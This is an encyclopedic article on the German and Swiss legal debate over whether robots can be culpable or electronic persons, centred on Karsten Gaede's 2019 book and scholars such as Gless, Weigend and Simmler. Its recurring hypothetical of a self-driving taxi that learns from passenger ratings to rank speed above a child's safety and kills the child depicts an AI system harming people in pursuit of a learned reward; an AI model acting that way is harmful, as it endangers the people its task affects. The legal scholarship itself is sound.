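# Karsten Gaede and the German-language debate on criminal law for robots

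## The debate on robots and criminal law, and Gaede's 2019 book

Robot criminal law (*Roboterstrafrecht*) concerns who, if anyone, is criminally responsible when an autonomous machine does harm, and whether the machine itself could be. It has had its own literature in Germany and Switzerland since about 2009. Its best-known authors are professors of criminal law who write about self-driving cars, care robots and search engines, which they collectively call "intelligent agents", meaning machines or programs that learn and choose their own steps towards a goal. Karsten Gaede, who teaches at Bucerius Law School in Hamburg, joined them in 2019 with a 97-page book whose title is a question about rights and punishments for robots.

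For a German lawyer, whether a robot can commit a crime is first of all a question about the structure of an offence. Most of the disagreements in this literature stem from one element of that structure.

### What an offence requires

A German court can convict someone only if a sequence of requirements is met. First, there must be a human act, meaning conduct that the will can govern. This excludes reflexes, movements in sleep and anything that a dog or a falling tree does. Second, the act must fit the description of an offence in a statute. For a death on the road, this is usually negligent homicide under section 222 of the Criminal Code, which covers anyone who causes a death through carelessness. Third, the act must be unlawful, as it normally is once it fits the statute, unless the person had a justification such as self-defence. Finally, the person must have acted culpably. Gless (2017),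 in *Von der Verantwortung einer E-Person*, writes that criminal law is addressed to human beings, and that people are prosecuted if they bring about the forbidden result intentionally or negligently, recognise the wrong in it and could reasonably have avoided the harm.

Culpability (*Schuld*) is personal blameworthiness for a wrongful act. An act can be unlawful without the person being culpable. A twelve-year-old who pushes a classmate in front of a tram acts unlawfully, but German law treats nobody under fourteen as culpable. An adult is also not culpable if mental illness makes it impossible to see that the act is wrong or to act on that insight. A court may not punish either of them, but it may send the ill adult to a secure hospital if that person is dangerous, because such a measure protects the public and expresses no blame. German law therefore already has a way of dealing with a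 dangerous being that does not deserve punishment, which is relevant to self-driving cars. Gless regards it as still unsettled when such a measure is enough and when the law needs punishment.

In 1952 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, gave the classic account of blame, which is that the offender chose to do wrong although he could have acted lawfully. Spilgies (2026), in *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck*, a review of a recent Kiel dissertation on artificial intelligence in criminal law, reports that Quarck starts from this formula and concludes that blame presupposes free will. Critics have long challenged that presupposition. Schiemann (2025), reviewing a volume of essays on the culpability principle, describes a recurring debate about culpability in which brain research revived the old problem of free will, lawyers have argued for years about a criminal law for companies,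 and the newest dispute is about AI.

The Federal Constitutional Court derives the principle that there is no punishment without culpability from human dignity and the rule of law. In its 2009 judgment on the Treaty of Lisbon, it counted this principle among the parts of the constitution that parliament cannot amend away. So a legislature that wanted to punish machines, in the full sense of the word, could not simply pass a statute. Either machines would have to be capable of culpability, on some defensible understanding of it, or the sanction would have to be something other than punishment.

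Companies have tested the principle for decades. A company can do harm on a large scale, but it has no conscience to appeal to, and German courts do not convict it. Courts and administrative authorities can fine it under the Act on Regulatory Offences when one of its managers commits a crime or breaches certain duties. The fine may be very large, but it is not formally a criminal punishment. In Switzerland, courts have been able to convict the company itself since 2003. Article 102 of the Swiss Criminal Code allows this when a crime occurred in the course of the company's business and poor organisation makes it impossible to attribute the crime to an individual. For a few offences, including bribery and money laundering, the company can be liable whether or not an individual is.

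Gless remarks that Germany's neighbours are more open here than Germany, and that the reasons for applying criminal law only to human individuals remain controversial among German scholars. She also describes how lawyers overcame the objection that a company cannot feel punishment. It seemed intuitively right that a fine hurts a business run for profit, although American proceedings against European firms have since shown how large a fine must be to be taken seriously. The comparison between robots and companies therefore recurs throughout the debate. One weakness is that a company acts only through people, whereas an autonomous machine is meant to operate without them.

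### Gless's self-driving taxi

Gless also gives the example that best shows the difficulty, in an article for the seventieth birthday of Kurt Seelmann, a legal philosopher at Basel. The example is serious, though the article's tone is not always solemn. It is based on the observation that a robot with a complicated task in unmapped surroundings can succeed only if it keeps analysing what it perceives and learns from it. Its makers therefore do not prescribe its individual steps, and it can learn the wrong things from experience.

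In a hypothetical case, a self-driving taxi has been operating for six months. Passengers in a hurry have often given it bad ratings, and no child has ever run out in front of it. It now has a passenger who is plainly late, and a child is playing at the edge of the road. Based on what it has learned, the taxi ranks the passenger's hurry above caution towards the child. The child steps into the road, and the taxi runs the child over.

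If the child dies, two requirements of an offence cause little trouble. The outward event fits the statute on negligent homicide, and nobody will find a justification for it. The other two, the act and culpability, are harder. It is unclear whether the taxi acted or something merely happened in it and, if it did act, whether anyone can sensibly blame it.

Three questions follow, and the scholars in this debate give different answers to each.

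1. Is the taxi culpable?
2. Could it be a legal person, with duties, liability or even rights of its own? The usual name for this proposed status is the electronic person, or e-person.
3. Which humans answer for what it did?

These questions are separate, because someone might deny that a machine can ever be blameworthy and still want it to be a legal person so that it can be sued for damages. Gless thinks private law and criminal law will quite likely diverge here. In her view, the robots of 2017 could not be blameworthy because they could not morally examine their own wishes.

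The third question, whether the people behind the system are criminally liable, may be the hardest. Gless expects that after such an accident, the victims' families and the public would turn to those who created the system and put it on the road. Their liability is unclear because the fatal ranking need not come from a programming fault. Those who might be liable include the developers, the manufacturer, the fleet operator and conceivably even the impatient passengers whose ratings taught the car. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a monograph on German doctrine, treats the reach of negligence and the duties of care of all these people as the most contested part of the subject. When a machine causes harm and existing rules allow no human to be blamed, scholars call this a responsibility gap. Quarck believes that such gaps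 exist, at least with self-learning systems. Spilgies objects that Quarck passes over the many authors who doubt this.

The taxi is a convenient hypothetical. It keeps learning in service, and its makers have let customer ratings influence how it drives near children. A prosecutor would surely begin with the makers' decision about ratings. The example also gives little support to the expectation that public anger will fall on the machine. Gless cites research on human-robot teams suggesting that people are more inclined to punish a machine if it looks human, and a taxi does not. Still, the case is realistic enough to show how a machine can do something dreadful without any single person having made an obvious mistake, and it makes each author commit to an answer.

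### Five other scholars

In a 2009 article on basic legal questions of robotics, Susanne Beck, of the University of Hannover, asked under what conditions a robot could become the perpetrator or victim of a crime. Forster and Rieder (2021) cite the article in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte* for the point that lawyers still have no uniform understanding of what artificial intelligence is. Eric Hilgendorf, of the University of Würzburg, joined the debate in 2010, when he founded a research centre for robot law there, and in 2012 he published an essay on whether robots can act culpably. Sabine Gless, of the University of Basel, and Thomas Weigend, of the University of Cologne, joined in 2014 with a long article on intelligent agents and criminal law. Monika Simmler, of the University of St. Gallen, joined in 2017 with an article written with Nora Markwalder.

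The two joint articles have different starting points. *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht* (Gleß and Weigend 2014) opens with a lawsuit that did not involve a robot. The wife of a former German president went to court because Google's search box completed her name with words she found insulting. No employee had chosen the words. A program had generated them by applying general rules to users' queries, and the press declared the algorithm guilty. *Roboter in der Verantwortung?* (Simmler and Markwalder 2017) begins with criminal law theory. Its subtitle refers to a new edition of the debate about the functional concept of culpability, the view that society ascribes culpability to uphold its norms rather than discovering it as a fact inside the offender.

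Hilgendorf's influence has come through institutions as well as ideas. The Würzburg centre grew out of a publicly funded project that he ran with the computer scientist Klaus Schilling from 2010 to 2016. In *Digitalisierung, Automatisierung, KI und Recht*, a volume for the centre's tenth anniversary, Beck, Kusche and Valerius (2020) write that it was the first institution of its kind in Germany and usually has about ten doctoral students. Its early work included examining whether a high-tech wheelchair could get official approval. It later worked on automated driving and cooperated with Audi, Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler. Hilgendorf also sat on the federal transport ministry's ethics commission for automated driving and, from 2018, on the European Union's expert group on AI.

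Ibold (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht*, found agreement that AI systems cannot "currently" be culpable, but disagreement about whether this might change. According to Spilgies (2026), the prevailing view rejects criminal liability for AI itself, both under present law and as a reform. Spilgies lists Simmler's 2025 book among the works supporting this view. It is now contested. Quarck wants to make strong AI, which he defines as AI that equals humans in its abilities, punishable as an e-person. Another 2025 dissertation, by Möllenbeck, argues for a separate criminal law for machines, starting from a human need to see them punished. In a review, Schiemann (2026) doubts that people have that need.

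### Gaede and his book

Gaede worked in other areas of criminal law before he turned to robots. *Prof. Dr. iur. Karsten Gaede*, an academic curriculum vitae dated March 2019, outlines his career. He was born in 1976 in Aschersleben, in what is now Saxony-Anhalt, studied law at Leipzig, took his doctorate while working at the University of Zurich, and spent two terms as a visitor at Cambridge. Zurich gave his dissertation its annual prize in 2006. He became a junior professor at Bucerius Law School in 2010 and has held a chair there since 2014 for German, European and international criminal law and procedure, specializing in medical, business and tax crime. In 2016 he turned down a chair at the Humboldt University in Berlin. He has also directed the school's Institute for Medical Law since 2017, and *Lebenslauf* (Gaede, 2022) shows that he still held that post in July 2022.

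Gaede's 2019 book on robots is slim by his usual standard. The publication list in Gaede (2022) includes a 900-page study of tax fraud from 2016 and a 1,329-page handbook of medical criminal law from 2020, of which he wrote 718 pages. The robot book partly fits his research interests, since his Bucerius Law School staff profile, *Professor Dr. Karsten Gaede*, lists the philosophy of law among them.

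Gaede had worked at Zurich as an assistant to Wolfgang Wohlers. Wohlers later edited the volume on the culpability principle with Seelmann, and Spilgies names Wohlers among those who doubt the responsibility gap. Gaede also co-edits the series in which Ibold's study appeared, and Ibold rejects criminal responsibility for AI outright. These connections place Gaede close to the debate but are not evidence of his own position in it.

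The full title of Gaede's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019) translates as "Artificial Intelligence – Rights and Punishments for Robots? A Plea for Regulating Artificial Intelligence beyond Its Mere Application". Nomos, a legal publisher in Baden-Baden, brought it out in print and online. The library catalogue and Gaede's publication list do not cover what prompted the book, how it proceeds, what its main thesis is, how reviewers received it or what Gaede has since said about AI. The title does not show whether he favours punishing robots.

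Gaede's book is volume 18 of *Robotik und Recht*, a series edited by Hilgendorf and Beck. The series ran to 31 volumes between 2012 and 2023 and then continued under a longer name. Their editorship does not imply that they agree with Gaede, since the series includes doctoral dissertations and conference proceedings, and volume 20, the anniversary collection for the Würzburg centre, has contributors from Brazil, China, Greece, Colombia and Turkey.

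The article by Gless and Weigend is from 2014, and Gless's taxi and the article by Simmler and Markwalder are both from 2017. All three predate Gaede's 2019 book, so he could respond to them. Any reply to him from Gless, Weigend or Simmler must be in later work, such as Simmler's book of 2025.

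## Whether a machine can be culpable

The usual case against machine culpability has four premises.

1. A machine does not act in the legal sense.
2. It could not have done otherwise.
3. It cannot grasp a norm or a reproach.
4. Punishment means nothing to it.

Any one of the four premises, if true, is enough to rule out prosecuting a machine, so anyone who favours prosecution must rebut them all. Gleß and Weigend examined these points in 2014 and concluded that courts could not punish intelligent agents at the time. They left open whether courts might do so one day.

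European courts once punished animals without relying on any of these premises. In 1474 a court in Basel tried a rooster that had supposedly laid an egg from which a basilisk would hatch, and sentenced it to death. Gleß and Weigend, who recount the case, report that historians still argue about the motive for animal trials. People may have wanted protection against the devil, or retribution against creatures that had left their God-given place. The trials ended with the Enlightenment, when lawyers came to justify punishment by its power to prevent crime. The idea that only a being with certain mental abilities deserves punishment is therefore fairly modern.

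### Action

Under the older "causal" theory of action, any willed movement of the body is an act, and little will is needed. The theory excludes only automatic reactions, such as certain reflexes, and cases where someone else uses the body as an object, as when A throws B at C. Gleß and Weigend compare vacuum cleaners and ordinary cars to B, because a person controls them. They accept that a learning, self-driving car, which nobody controls from moment to moment, can make "willed" decisions in this minimal sense. A search engine is a harder case because it involves no bodily movement.

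The "final" theory, whose main proponent was Hans Welzel, is stricter because it requires an act to express a will that aims at a goal. A drone can choose only the steps towards a target that people have chosen. Gleß and Weigend add that the machine would have to know what it was doing and that this might affect other people's lives. They did not attribute such knowledge to the machines of 2014. They treat whether a machine acts as mostly a matter of definition, since fewer machines qualify if the definition requires more self-aware purpose.

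Some lawyers consider the question settled at this point. In *Lernende Roboter und Fahrlässigkeitsdelikt*, an article on learning robots and negligence, Yuan avoids the word "behaviour" for robots because the criminal-law doctrine of action concerns only humans. Yuan points out that engineers who call a robot autonomous mean that it can pursue a fixed goal in surroundings nobody described to it in advance, not that it has free will. Yuan fears that the word will lead lawyers to blame the machine and excuse the programmer. The warning about language is sensible, but it does not explain why only humans should be able to act.

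Yuan also reports a definition from Hilgendorf's 2012 essay *Können Roboter schuldhaft handeln?* ("Can robots act culpably?"), in Beck's collection *Jenseits von Mensch und Maschine*. Hilgendorf calls a machine autonomous in the technical sense if it operates independently of human input in the individual case. A thermostat meets that standard, so this kind of autonomy cannot be enough for culpability. Yuan's footnote does not give Hilgendorf's answer to the question in the essay's title.

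### The ability to do otherwise

The Federal Court of Justice based its 1952 formula for culpability on the view that human beings are made for free and moral self-determination. Gleß and Weigend concede that this view seems to exclude even the cleverest machine, since people see a computer as carrying out its program.

The obvious reply is that the same may be true of people. Brain researchers have attacked the assumption of free will, and human decisions also have causes in genes, upbringing and surroundings. Gleß and Weigend think the law need not wait for this debate to be settled. They write that most criminal lawyers had accepted, well before the recent brain research, that a finding of culpability concerns social expectations rather than the offender's neurons. If that is right, a machine's lack of free will is not enough on its own to rule out culpability.

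One way around the problem is to ask whether an imagined ordinary person would have obeyed the law in the offender's situation. Spilgies explains that those who use this comparison want to avoid having to prove free will, though they do not generally deny it. The method works poorly for machines. A self-driving taxi would naturally be compared with a better-trained taxi, and a finding that the better-trained one would have braked is a finding about the training. Spilgies also criticises Quarck for assuming that autonomous robots are undetermined, because engineers would then have to build into a machine something that nobody can demonstrate in humans.

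Tatjana Hörnle, a criminal law theorist, would drop the reproach "you could have decided otherwise" for everyone. According to Schiemann (2025), in *Wolfgang Wohlers/Kurt Seelmann (Hrsg.): Schuldgrundsatz*, she considers it unfair because nobody could have decided differently at the same moment and under identical conditions. She argues that a conviction should censure only the wrongful conduct. Schiemann doubts that wrongful conduct alone can justify sending someone to prison.

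Hörnle's proposal would remove the second premise, but it would not automatically allow machines to be punished. She would exempt children and people whose severe mental illness leaves them without the minimum understanding and ability to communicate that a defendant needs at trial. A self-driving taxi falls below that minimum, but a system that can discuss the charge in fluent German may meet at least the communication requirement.

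### Understanding a norm and a reproach

For Gleß and Weigend, culpability depends mainly on conscience. A culpable agent must be able to judge itself and its earlier decisions by an ethical standard, and so have "a good or bad conscience". They take this idea from Locke and Kant, for whom a person is a being that can reflect on itself. A being conscious of its own freedom necessarily sees its deeds as its own, and others may then hold it responsible for them. An agent without this ability cannot answer a reproach, so ethical dialogue with it is impossible. Others can only protect themselves against the danger it poses, as they would with a wild animal.

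They then test their criterion with a delivery drone. The drone must deliver a parcel by five in the afternoon and behave considerately on the way, for instance by not flying low over hospitals. It receives bonus points for keeping such rules and penalty points for breaking them, in proportion to the seriousness of the breach. After each trip it adds up the score and adjusts its next route. If it flies over several hospitals anyway, it has broken a rule that it can represent, and its own scoring counts the breach as bad.

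Gleß and Weigend think that blaming this drone is conceivable, but would make sense only if the points did for the drone what ethical self-assessment does for a person. Lawyers would also have to loosen the requirement that an offender can see that the act is wrong. It would have to be enough for the agent to recognise conduct as undesirable and give it a negative internal rating for that reason. In 2014 they thought this was a remote prospect, since research on building ethical rules into machines was still at an early stage.

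Part of Gleß and Weigend's evidence is out of date. They observed that a search engine forbidden to complete a woman's name with "prostitution" would not readily infer that "call girl" was forbidden too. A current language model can easily make that inference, and many systems can now also explain why a rule exists and criticise their own earlier answers. This does not settle whether a machine can be culpable, because Gleß and Weigend require an agent that holds itself to account, and they warn that people unconsciously read human motives into a program's responses. But their test has become harder to apply. A lawyer in 2014 could point to machines that plainly did not understand the rule, but would now have to say what is still missing from a machine that talks about its mistakes much as a person would.

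### Whether punishment can reach a machine

Even a culpable machine might be impossible to punish. Gleß and Weigend go through the available penalties. A fine does not work, because the machine has no property, or at least cannot understand that it has any. Its operator or a liability fund would pay instead. A fine on a company, by contrast, eventually reaches the people who own it. Destroying or completely reprogramming a robot looks from outside like a death penalty, but it does not affect the robot as death affects a person, unless the robot has something like a human will to live. The robot also cannot understand being scrapped as a rebuke for what it did, though onlookers may see it that way.

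To change this, engineers would have to build agents that connect certain outward changes with moral disapproval of their own conduct. This would be the last of the steps Gleß and Weigend describe, after the capacity for moral self-assessment, and they expected the whole process to take a long time. The goal is also peculiar, because someone would have to make a machine capable, in some sense, of suffering a penalty so that a court could impose one.

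German theorists of punishment give the public an important place, and an opponent might argue that the offender's feelings do not matter because punishment is addressed to the public as much as to the offender. According to Schiemann, Weigend argued in a 2024 chapter that criminal law exists to prevent crime and the social erosion that follows from it, through retributive penalties that satisfy a wish for justice. But in his account the severity of the penalties corresponds to the offender's culpability, so they cannot replace it. Luís Greco, in the same volume, treats culpability as the reason why an offender may not complain about the punishment, which has no application to a driverless taxi because it has no complaint to make.

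Gless returned to the question in a chapter of her own in that volume, written as a thought experiment. She concluded, much as she had ten years earlier, that even if lawyers accepted some form of robot culpability, the machine's insensitivity to punishment would remain a problem.

### The functional concept of culpability

The strongest support for machine culpability comes from the functional concept of culpability, which lawyers developed for humans and which is associated above all with Günther Jakobs. On this view, society ascribes culpability to uphold its norms. Unlike a falling tree that kills someone, a murderer contradicts a norm, and the conviction publicly affirms that the norm still holds.

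Simmler and Markwalder applied this concept to robots in their 2017 article. Their English article that followed, *Guilty Robots?* (2018), distinguishes four kinds of case. Someone may deliberately program a robot to commit a crime, in which case the robot is merely a tool. Faulty programming may cause the harm, which raises questions of negligence. A robot may face a moral dilemma, such as running over one child to save two others. Finally, a robot may develop a momentum of its own that nobody can trace back to a single programming decision.

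Simmler and Markwalder concentrate on the last kind, which they think raises the old puzzle of free will. Everyone assumes that a human act has causes, but because nobody can trace them exactly, people attribute the act to the person. A machine whose workings are equally hard to trace might come to be treated the same way. In their view, blameworthiness is "inherently socially constructed" but not arbitrary, because it follows the way people actually deal with one another and has to serve the function of criminal law. A robot could therefore be guilty if society came to regard robots as suitable bearers of responsibility, and Simmler and Markwalder consider this neither unrealistic nor unlikely in the future.

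They expect humanoid robots, along with self-driving cars, to shape the debate. Their examples are Nao, whose shoulders droop when it is "sad", and Pepper, which acts as if afraid of the dark. These examples expose a weakness in the theory. If culpability depends on social perception, a robot with an expressive face may become culpable sooner than a far more capable program on a server, although the face has nothing to do with understanding a norm.

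Gleß and Weigend also discuss the functional concept, and they differ most clearly from Simmler and Markwalder here. They agree that society ascribes culpability, but hold that it cannot do so at will, because careless ascription would endanger the social purpose of criminal law. They make the capacity for ethical self-reflection a minimum condition. For Simmler and Markwalder, the decisive change would be in how people regard robots, while Gleß and Weigend also require a change in the robots themselves.

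The two 2024 chapters, one by Gless and one by Wohlers, are even more cautious. Schiemann reports that Gless thinks the traditional concept of culpability must fail for robots and that only a pragmatic, functional one offers a starting point. Lawyers would first have to work out an equivalent of human culpability that could both justify and limit a prosecution. They could then borrow much from corporate criminal law. Wohlers asks when people would have good reason to respond to a machine with the attitudes they take towards one another, such as resentment. He thinks robots are unlikely to meet the present requirements of culpability. Those requirements could change, but in his view even a functional understanding gives no good reason to call for criminal liability for robots now or in the foreseeable future. He would rather re-examine the rules for holding the people behind the system responsible.

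Another objection to the functional concept is that it is circular. Its supporters derive culpability from the public's need to see a norm upheld. Spilgies replies that the public has this need only if it already regards the wrongdoer as someone who can challenge the norm. If asserting the need were enough, one could also justify punishing small children. He adopts the textbook writer Helmut Frister's condition that robots remain outside criminal law until people see them as an *alter ego* and take robots' conduct as seriously as other people's when deciding how to live.

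This objection weakens the claim that society needs machine punishment today more than it weakens the position of Simmler and Markwalder, who describe what would have to happen first. It is also why Simmler need not have changed her mind to appear among the opponents of machine liability in 2025, since on a functional view, whether a machine can be culpable depends on the society in question.

### The taxi under these tests

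Under the causal theory of action, Gless's taxi acted when it put a late passenger's hurry ahead of caution towards a child. Under the finalist theory it probably did not, because its makers had set its goals and it had no relevant understanding of what a child was.

The taxi, like the drone, had a points system. Passengers' ratings rewarded speed, and the taxi had no experience with children to count against speeding. It does not meet even the loosened test that Gleß and Weigend imagine, because it did not recognise its conduct as undesirable. Under section 17 of the German Criminal Code, a person in a similar position, who fails to see that an act is wrong and could not have avoided the mistake, is not culpable. The more the ratings misled the taxi, the weaker the case against it and the stronger the case against whoever let the ratings influence it. The result might change if the makers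 had also penalised fast driving near children and the taxi had accepted the penalty for the sake of a good rating. That would resemble the case of the drone over the hospitals, though a critic could still describe it as two badly weighted numbers.

On Simmler and Markwalder's approach, whether the taxi can be responsible depends on how the people around the accident react. The child's parents might well curse the taxi, but they would hardly expect remorse from it, and they would want the operator to take its other taxis off the road. As long as people react this way, the taxi is not a suitable bearer of responsibility. Wohlers would also see no good reason to resent it.

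### Möllenbeck's "retribution gap"

Lisa Möllenbeck's 2025 dissertation, *Maschinenstrafrecht* ("Machine Criminal Law"), addresses the reaction left unsatisfied in the taxi example. According to the summary in Schiemann's *Lisa Möllenbeck* (2026), Möllenbeck sees good reasons to equate what a learning system does with a human act, and thinks it at least defensible that a sufficiently complex AI could think as humans do. But she considers machines still too different from people to be responsible under present law. Since often no human is liable for negligence either, she identifies a "retribution gap" (*Vergeltungslücke*) between the human need to see the AI punished and what the law provides.

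Möllenbeck thinks that only one purpose of punishment carries over to AI, which is to bring the offender to accept a prohibition. In Möllenbeck's view, penalties would give the machine impulses to stop or change its behaviour. Schiemann also criticises the book for not explaining how this would work technically.

The proposed sanction is reprogramming, carried out either by the state or by the programmer or manufacturer on the state's orders. Möllenbeck wants this to fall under a kind of state disciplinary law rather than count as punishment. Schiemann objects that disciplinary law protects institutions, such as the civil service, against breaches of duty by their own members, and that a robot is not a member of such an institution. She prefers another option that Möllenbeck mentions, a form of liability law combined with a right of control. She still credits Möllenbeck with going beyond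 a flat refusal to consider sanctions for AI.

If people really want retribution, reprogramming that expresses no blame will not satisfy them, so it does not close the gap that was supposed to justify it. In the taxi's case, the manufacturer would presumably correct the software in every car of the same model, including those that had never hurt anyone, as it would for any defect. Reprogramming intended as a penalty raises other objections. Spilgies recalls that the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued for such a penalty in 2008 and that Sascha Ziemann criticised him, both on constitutional grounds and for reviving a way of thinking about punishment that criminal lawyers believed they had left behind.

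### Present-day AI and Gaede's position

Recent authors do not think that today's systems have changed the answer. Wohlers regards current AI as far from an autonomous actor responsible for its own conduct, and Möllenbeck's "still too different" suggests the same view. Some of these judgments predate the AI agents that now carry out long tasks on their own. Gless's and Wohlers's chapters come from a workshop in June 2022, and Ibold took account of literature only up to September 2023. Spilgies, writing in 2026, does not discuss those agents, but greater ability alone would not change his conclusion, because he makes culpability depend on whether people accept robots as their equals.

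Neither Spilgies nor Schiemann cites Gaede in the three reviews, though Spilgies complains at some length about the literature that Quarck overlooked. The catalogue record of Gaede's book does not show which of the four premises he accepts, whether he rejects machine punishment permanently or only for present systems, or where he disagrees with the other authors.

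## Electronic persons and rights for machines

Hawighorst (2026) explains in *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz* that the law today recognises two kinds of legal person, human beings and juristic persons such as companies, and treats everything else as an object. She has no doubt that AI systems are objects at present. An electronic person would be a third kind of legal person, but authors use the term for three different proposals.

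### Three meanings of "electronic person"

Most supporters of the e-person have private law in mind. They want the machine itself to owe damages and to have assets to pay them. Far fewer want it to be subject to criminal law, so that a court could convict it. A machine might also hold rights for its own sake, in which case someone who destroyed it without good reason would wrong the machine as well as its owner.

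Companies show that the first status does not entail the other two. A German limited company owns property, signs contracts and pays damages when one of its lorries hits a cyclist, but German courts do not convict it of crimes. Article 19 of the constitution grants it the basic rights that suit its nature, which include property but not human dignity. Its shareholders may dissolve it whenever they like, and nobody thinks this wrongs the company.

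Other examples show that the remaining two can occur separately. Roman slaves were property and could own nothing, but the authorities punished them for crimes. A newborn child in Germany has full human dignity, although it cannot commit a crime and is not liable for damage it causes. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, although a river cannot think.

### The European Parliament's proposal

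The term entered politics on 16 February 2017, when the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil-law rules for robotics. In paragraph 59, Parliament asked the European Commission to examine several ways of paying for damage that robots cause. These included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, limited liability for manufacturers and owners who pay into the fund, and a registration number for each robot. The last option, point (f), was to create a special legal status "in the long run", so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties.

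Parliament asked the Commission only to study the option of giving autonomous robots the status of electronic persons, so Forster and Rieder go too far when they write that it called on the Commission to grant that status. Parliament was also concerned only with compensation, and point (f) mentions neither punishment nor any interest of the robot's own.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics, from fourteen European countries, objected to the new status in an open letter to the Commission. They thought that Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, partly under the influence of science fiction, and had wrongly assumed that nobody could prove liability for a self-learning machine. They also objected to the possible models for the status. If lawmakers modelled it on human beings, robots would acquire human rights, including dignity, pay and citizenship.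 If lawmakers modelled it on companies, people would have to represent and direct the robot, and the signatories saw no such people. They found a similar difficulty with the trust in English and American law, which needs a human trustee.

The warning about human rights has little force against a status that covers only damages. The point about companies is stronger, but a statute could require every e-person to have a human representative. Hawighorst's design includes one, along with an entry in a public register and money set aside to cover liability.

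The proposal made no further progress in Brussels. In June 2019 the EU's expert group on AI urged lawmakers not to make AI systems legal persons, and that November a separate expert group on liability called the step unnecessary. By October 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems have neither legal personality nor a human conscience. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not provide for electronic persons. Lawmakers instead extended existing liability through a directive of the same year, which treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for its defects regardless of fault. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

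### A machine that owes money

Forster and Rieder give the private-law case for the e-person in detail. In high-frequency trading, an algorithm determines when to place an order and how large it should be, but the German Civil Code does not provide for declarations made by a machine. Treating the program as a messenger fits poorly, because a messenger delivers somebody else's declaration and this program produces its own. If the program is instead treated as an agent and exceeds its authority, section 179 of the Code makes it liable, but it has nothing to pay with. When a machine causes an accident, a user who could not control it is hardly at fault, and German courts have refused to extend strict liability by analogy, so the user cannot be treated like the keeper of a dangerous animal.

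Forster and Rieder compare four remedies. Lawmakers could give robots only the capacity to make contracts, but under the Civil Code that capacity presupposes the capacity to have rights, although Roman law could separate the two. They could instead give robots full legal capacity, which would raise the question of whether a robot may marry or inherit. A third option is to set up a company around each robot, with a fund behind it. Forster and Rieder trace this idea to the private law specialist Christiane Wendehorst and consider it artificial and roundabout. They prefer a new category with only the rights and duties that dealings with robots require.

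For this tailored category, Forster and Rieder rely partly on Beck, who wrote a 2013 essay on the advantages and disadvantages of introducing an electronic person. They also cite her on where the money might come from, either compulsory insurance or a fund to which producers and operators contribute. They do not make clear whether Beck, on balance, wanted lawmakers to introduce the status. They themselves report two doubts about the scheme: an AI may have no identifiable location, even with a register, and a fund may become insolvent.

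More fundamentally, if producers and operators pay the premiums, an injured person could claim directly from the insurer, and the e-person would add little except a name for the defendant. Forster and Rieder mention an ancient lawsuit that illustrates this. Landowners in Asia Minor sued a river that had flooded their fields, and the fine came out of the ferry tolls, so the ferry passengers paid it.

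Wendehorst (2020), who teaches at the University of Vienna, rejects the e-person outright. She thinks any real gaps in liability have more to do with networked devices, because it is hard to find out which device caused the damage. An e-person would not help an injured person who did not know which machine to sue.

Forster and Rieder reserve the status for robots with "strong AI", by which they mean systems so complex that people may no longer be able to predict or control their decisions. Many existing systems would qualify. Quarck uses the term for AI that equals human beings, so the two proposals concern very different machines. Forster and Rieder's discussion of private law does not cite Gaede.

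### A machine that a court could convict

Gless expects private law and criminal law to diverge because they need a legal person for different purposes, and she cites Beck's 2009 article in support. Private lawyers can design a status around the standard of liability, the available assets and the incentives for producers, buyers, operators and users. But a criminal court needs a defendant that can recognise a prohibition through ethical reflection on itself. Gless adds that this ability must be general, so a machine that people perceive as merely carrying out tasks in one narrow field cannot be an addressee of criminal law, however well it knows the rules of that field.

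In her explanation, Gless draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order volitions, which are wishes about one's own wishes. Someone who wants chocolate can ask whether it would be better not to want it. Gless finds the same requirement in Hannah Arendt, who held that a thinking being limits its own conduct because it knows it has to live with itself. Gless can easily imagine androids that test their choices against a higher set of values, but warns against picturing a little human being inside every robot.

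Children also lack this ability at first, and the law still treats them as persons. Gless points out that robots, unlike children, come into the world as artefacts with no prospect of growing up. At least as people saw them in 2017, robots would always depend on human maintenance and supervision.

Her essay ends with a draft statute by Seelmann, written in a not entirely serious setting. It would apply when an e-person commits an offence that nobody can attribute to a human or a company. The penalty is a lifelong electronic pillory or, in minor cases, loss of power for up to a week. Seelmann defines an e-person as a "transcendental synthesis of apperception", Kant's term for roughly a unified self-consciousness, that is capable of second-order willing and was made, not begotten. The last phrase reverses the Christian creed, which describes Christ as begotten, not made.

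The joke contains a real proposal. Seelmann's e-person would answer only where no case against its makers was possible, so they could not use it as a shield. But the definition excludes every machine without second-order willing, and these are the machines most likely to cause a responsibility gap. Gless adds that offenders must understand that they did wrong and are suffering for it, and that the public must be able to tell a punishment from a protective measure. Cutting a machine's power for a week meets neither condition if it then simply resumes work.

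Gerhard Seher, a criminal lawyer, wrote a chapter on personhood in criminal law for *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht*, edited by Gless and Seelmann (2016). Spilgies cites him, together with Wohlers and Bijan Fateh-Moghadam, for the view that a robot lacks the standing to challenge a norm because it is not a person equal to others. On this view, a statute alone could not create a punishable e-person. Parliament can create a debtor by ordering an entry in a register, but it cannot make people care about a machine's view of a criminal norm such as the law against homicide.

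Jonathan Erhardt and Martino Mona wrote the next chapter in the same collection, on the philosophical foundations of robot personhood. According to Spilgies, they tie personhood to properties that an entity really has. Machines could qualify more easily on this view than on Seher's, since a machine might acquire the properties before anyone was ready to accept it as an equal.

Hilgendorf's position is less clear. Gless cites his 2012 essay for the requirement that the offender, or at least the people around the offender, should experience punishment as an evil. That condition applies to punishing anyone, so it does not settle whether he would accept an e-person. He belonged to the EU expert group that advised against legal personality, but the group had 52 members, so its advice is weak evidence of his own view.

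### Quarck's punishable e-person

Quarck's case starts with the responsibility gap. If manufacturers, programmers and users of a self-learning system all take due care, any remaining danger usually counts as a permitted risk, one that society accepts for the sake of a useful activity. Nobody is then negligent, even if someone dies. Quarck thinks the law cannot tolerate this, because people would lose confidence in a norm if its breach had no consequences.

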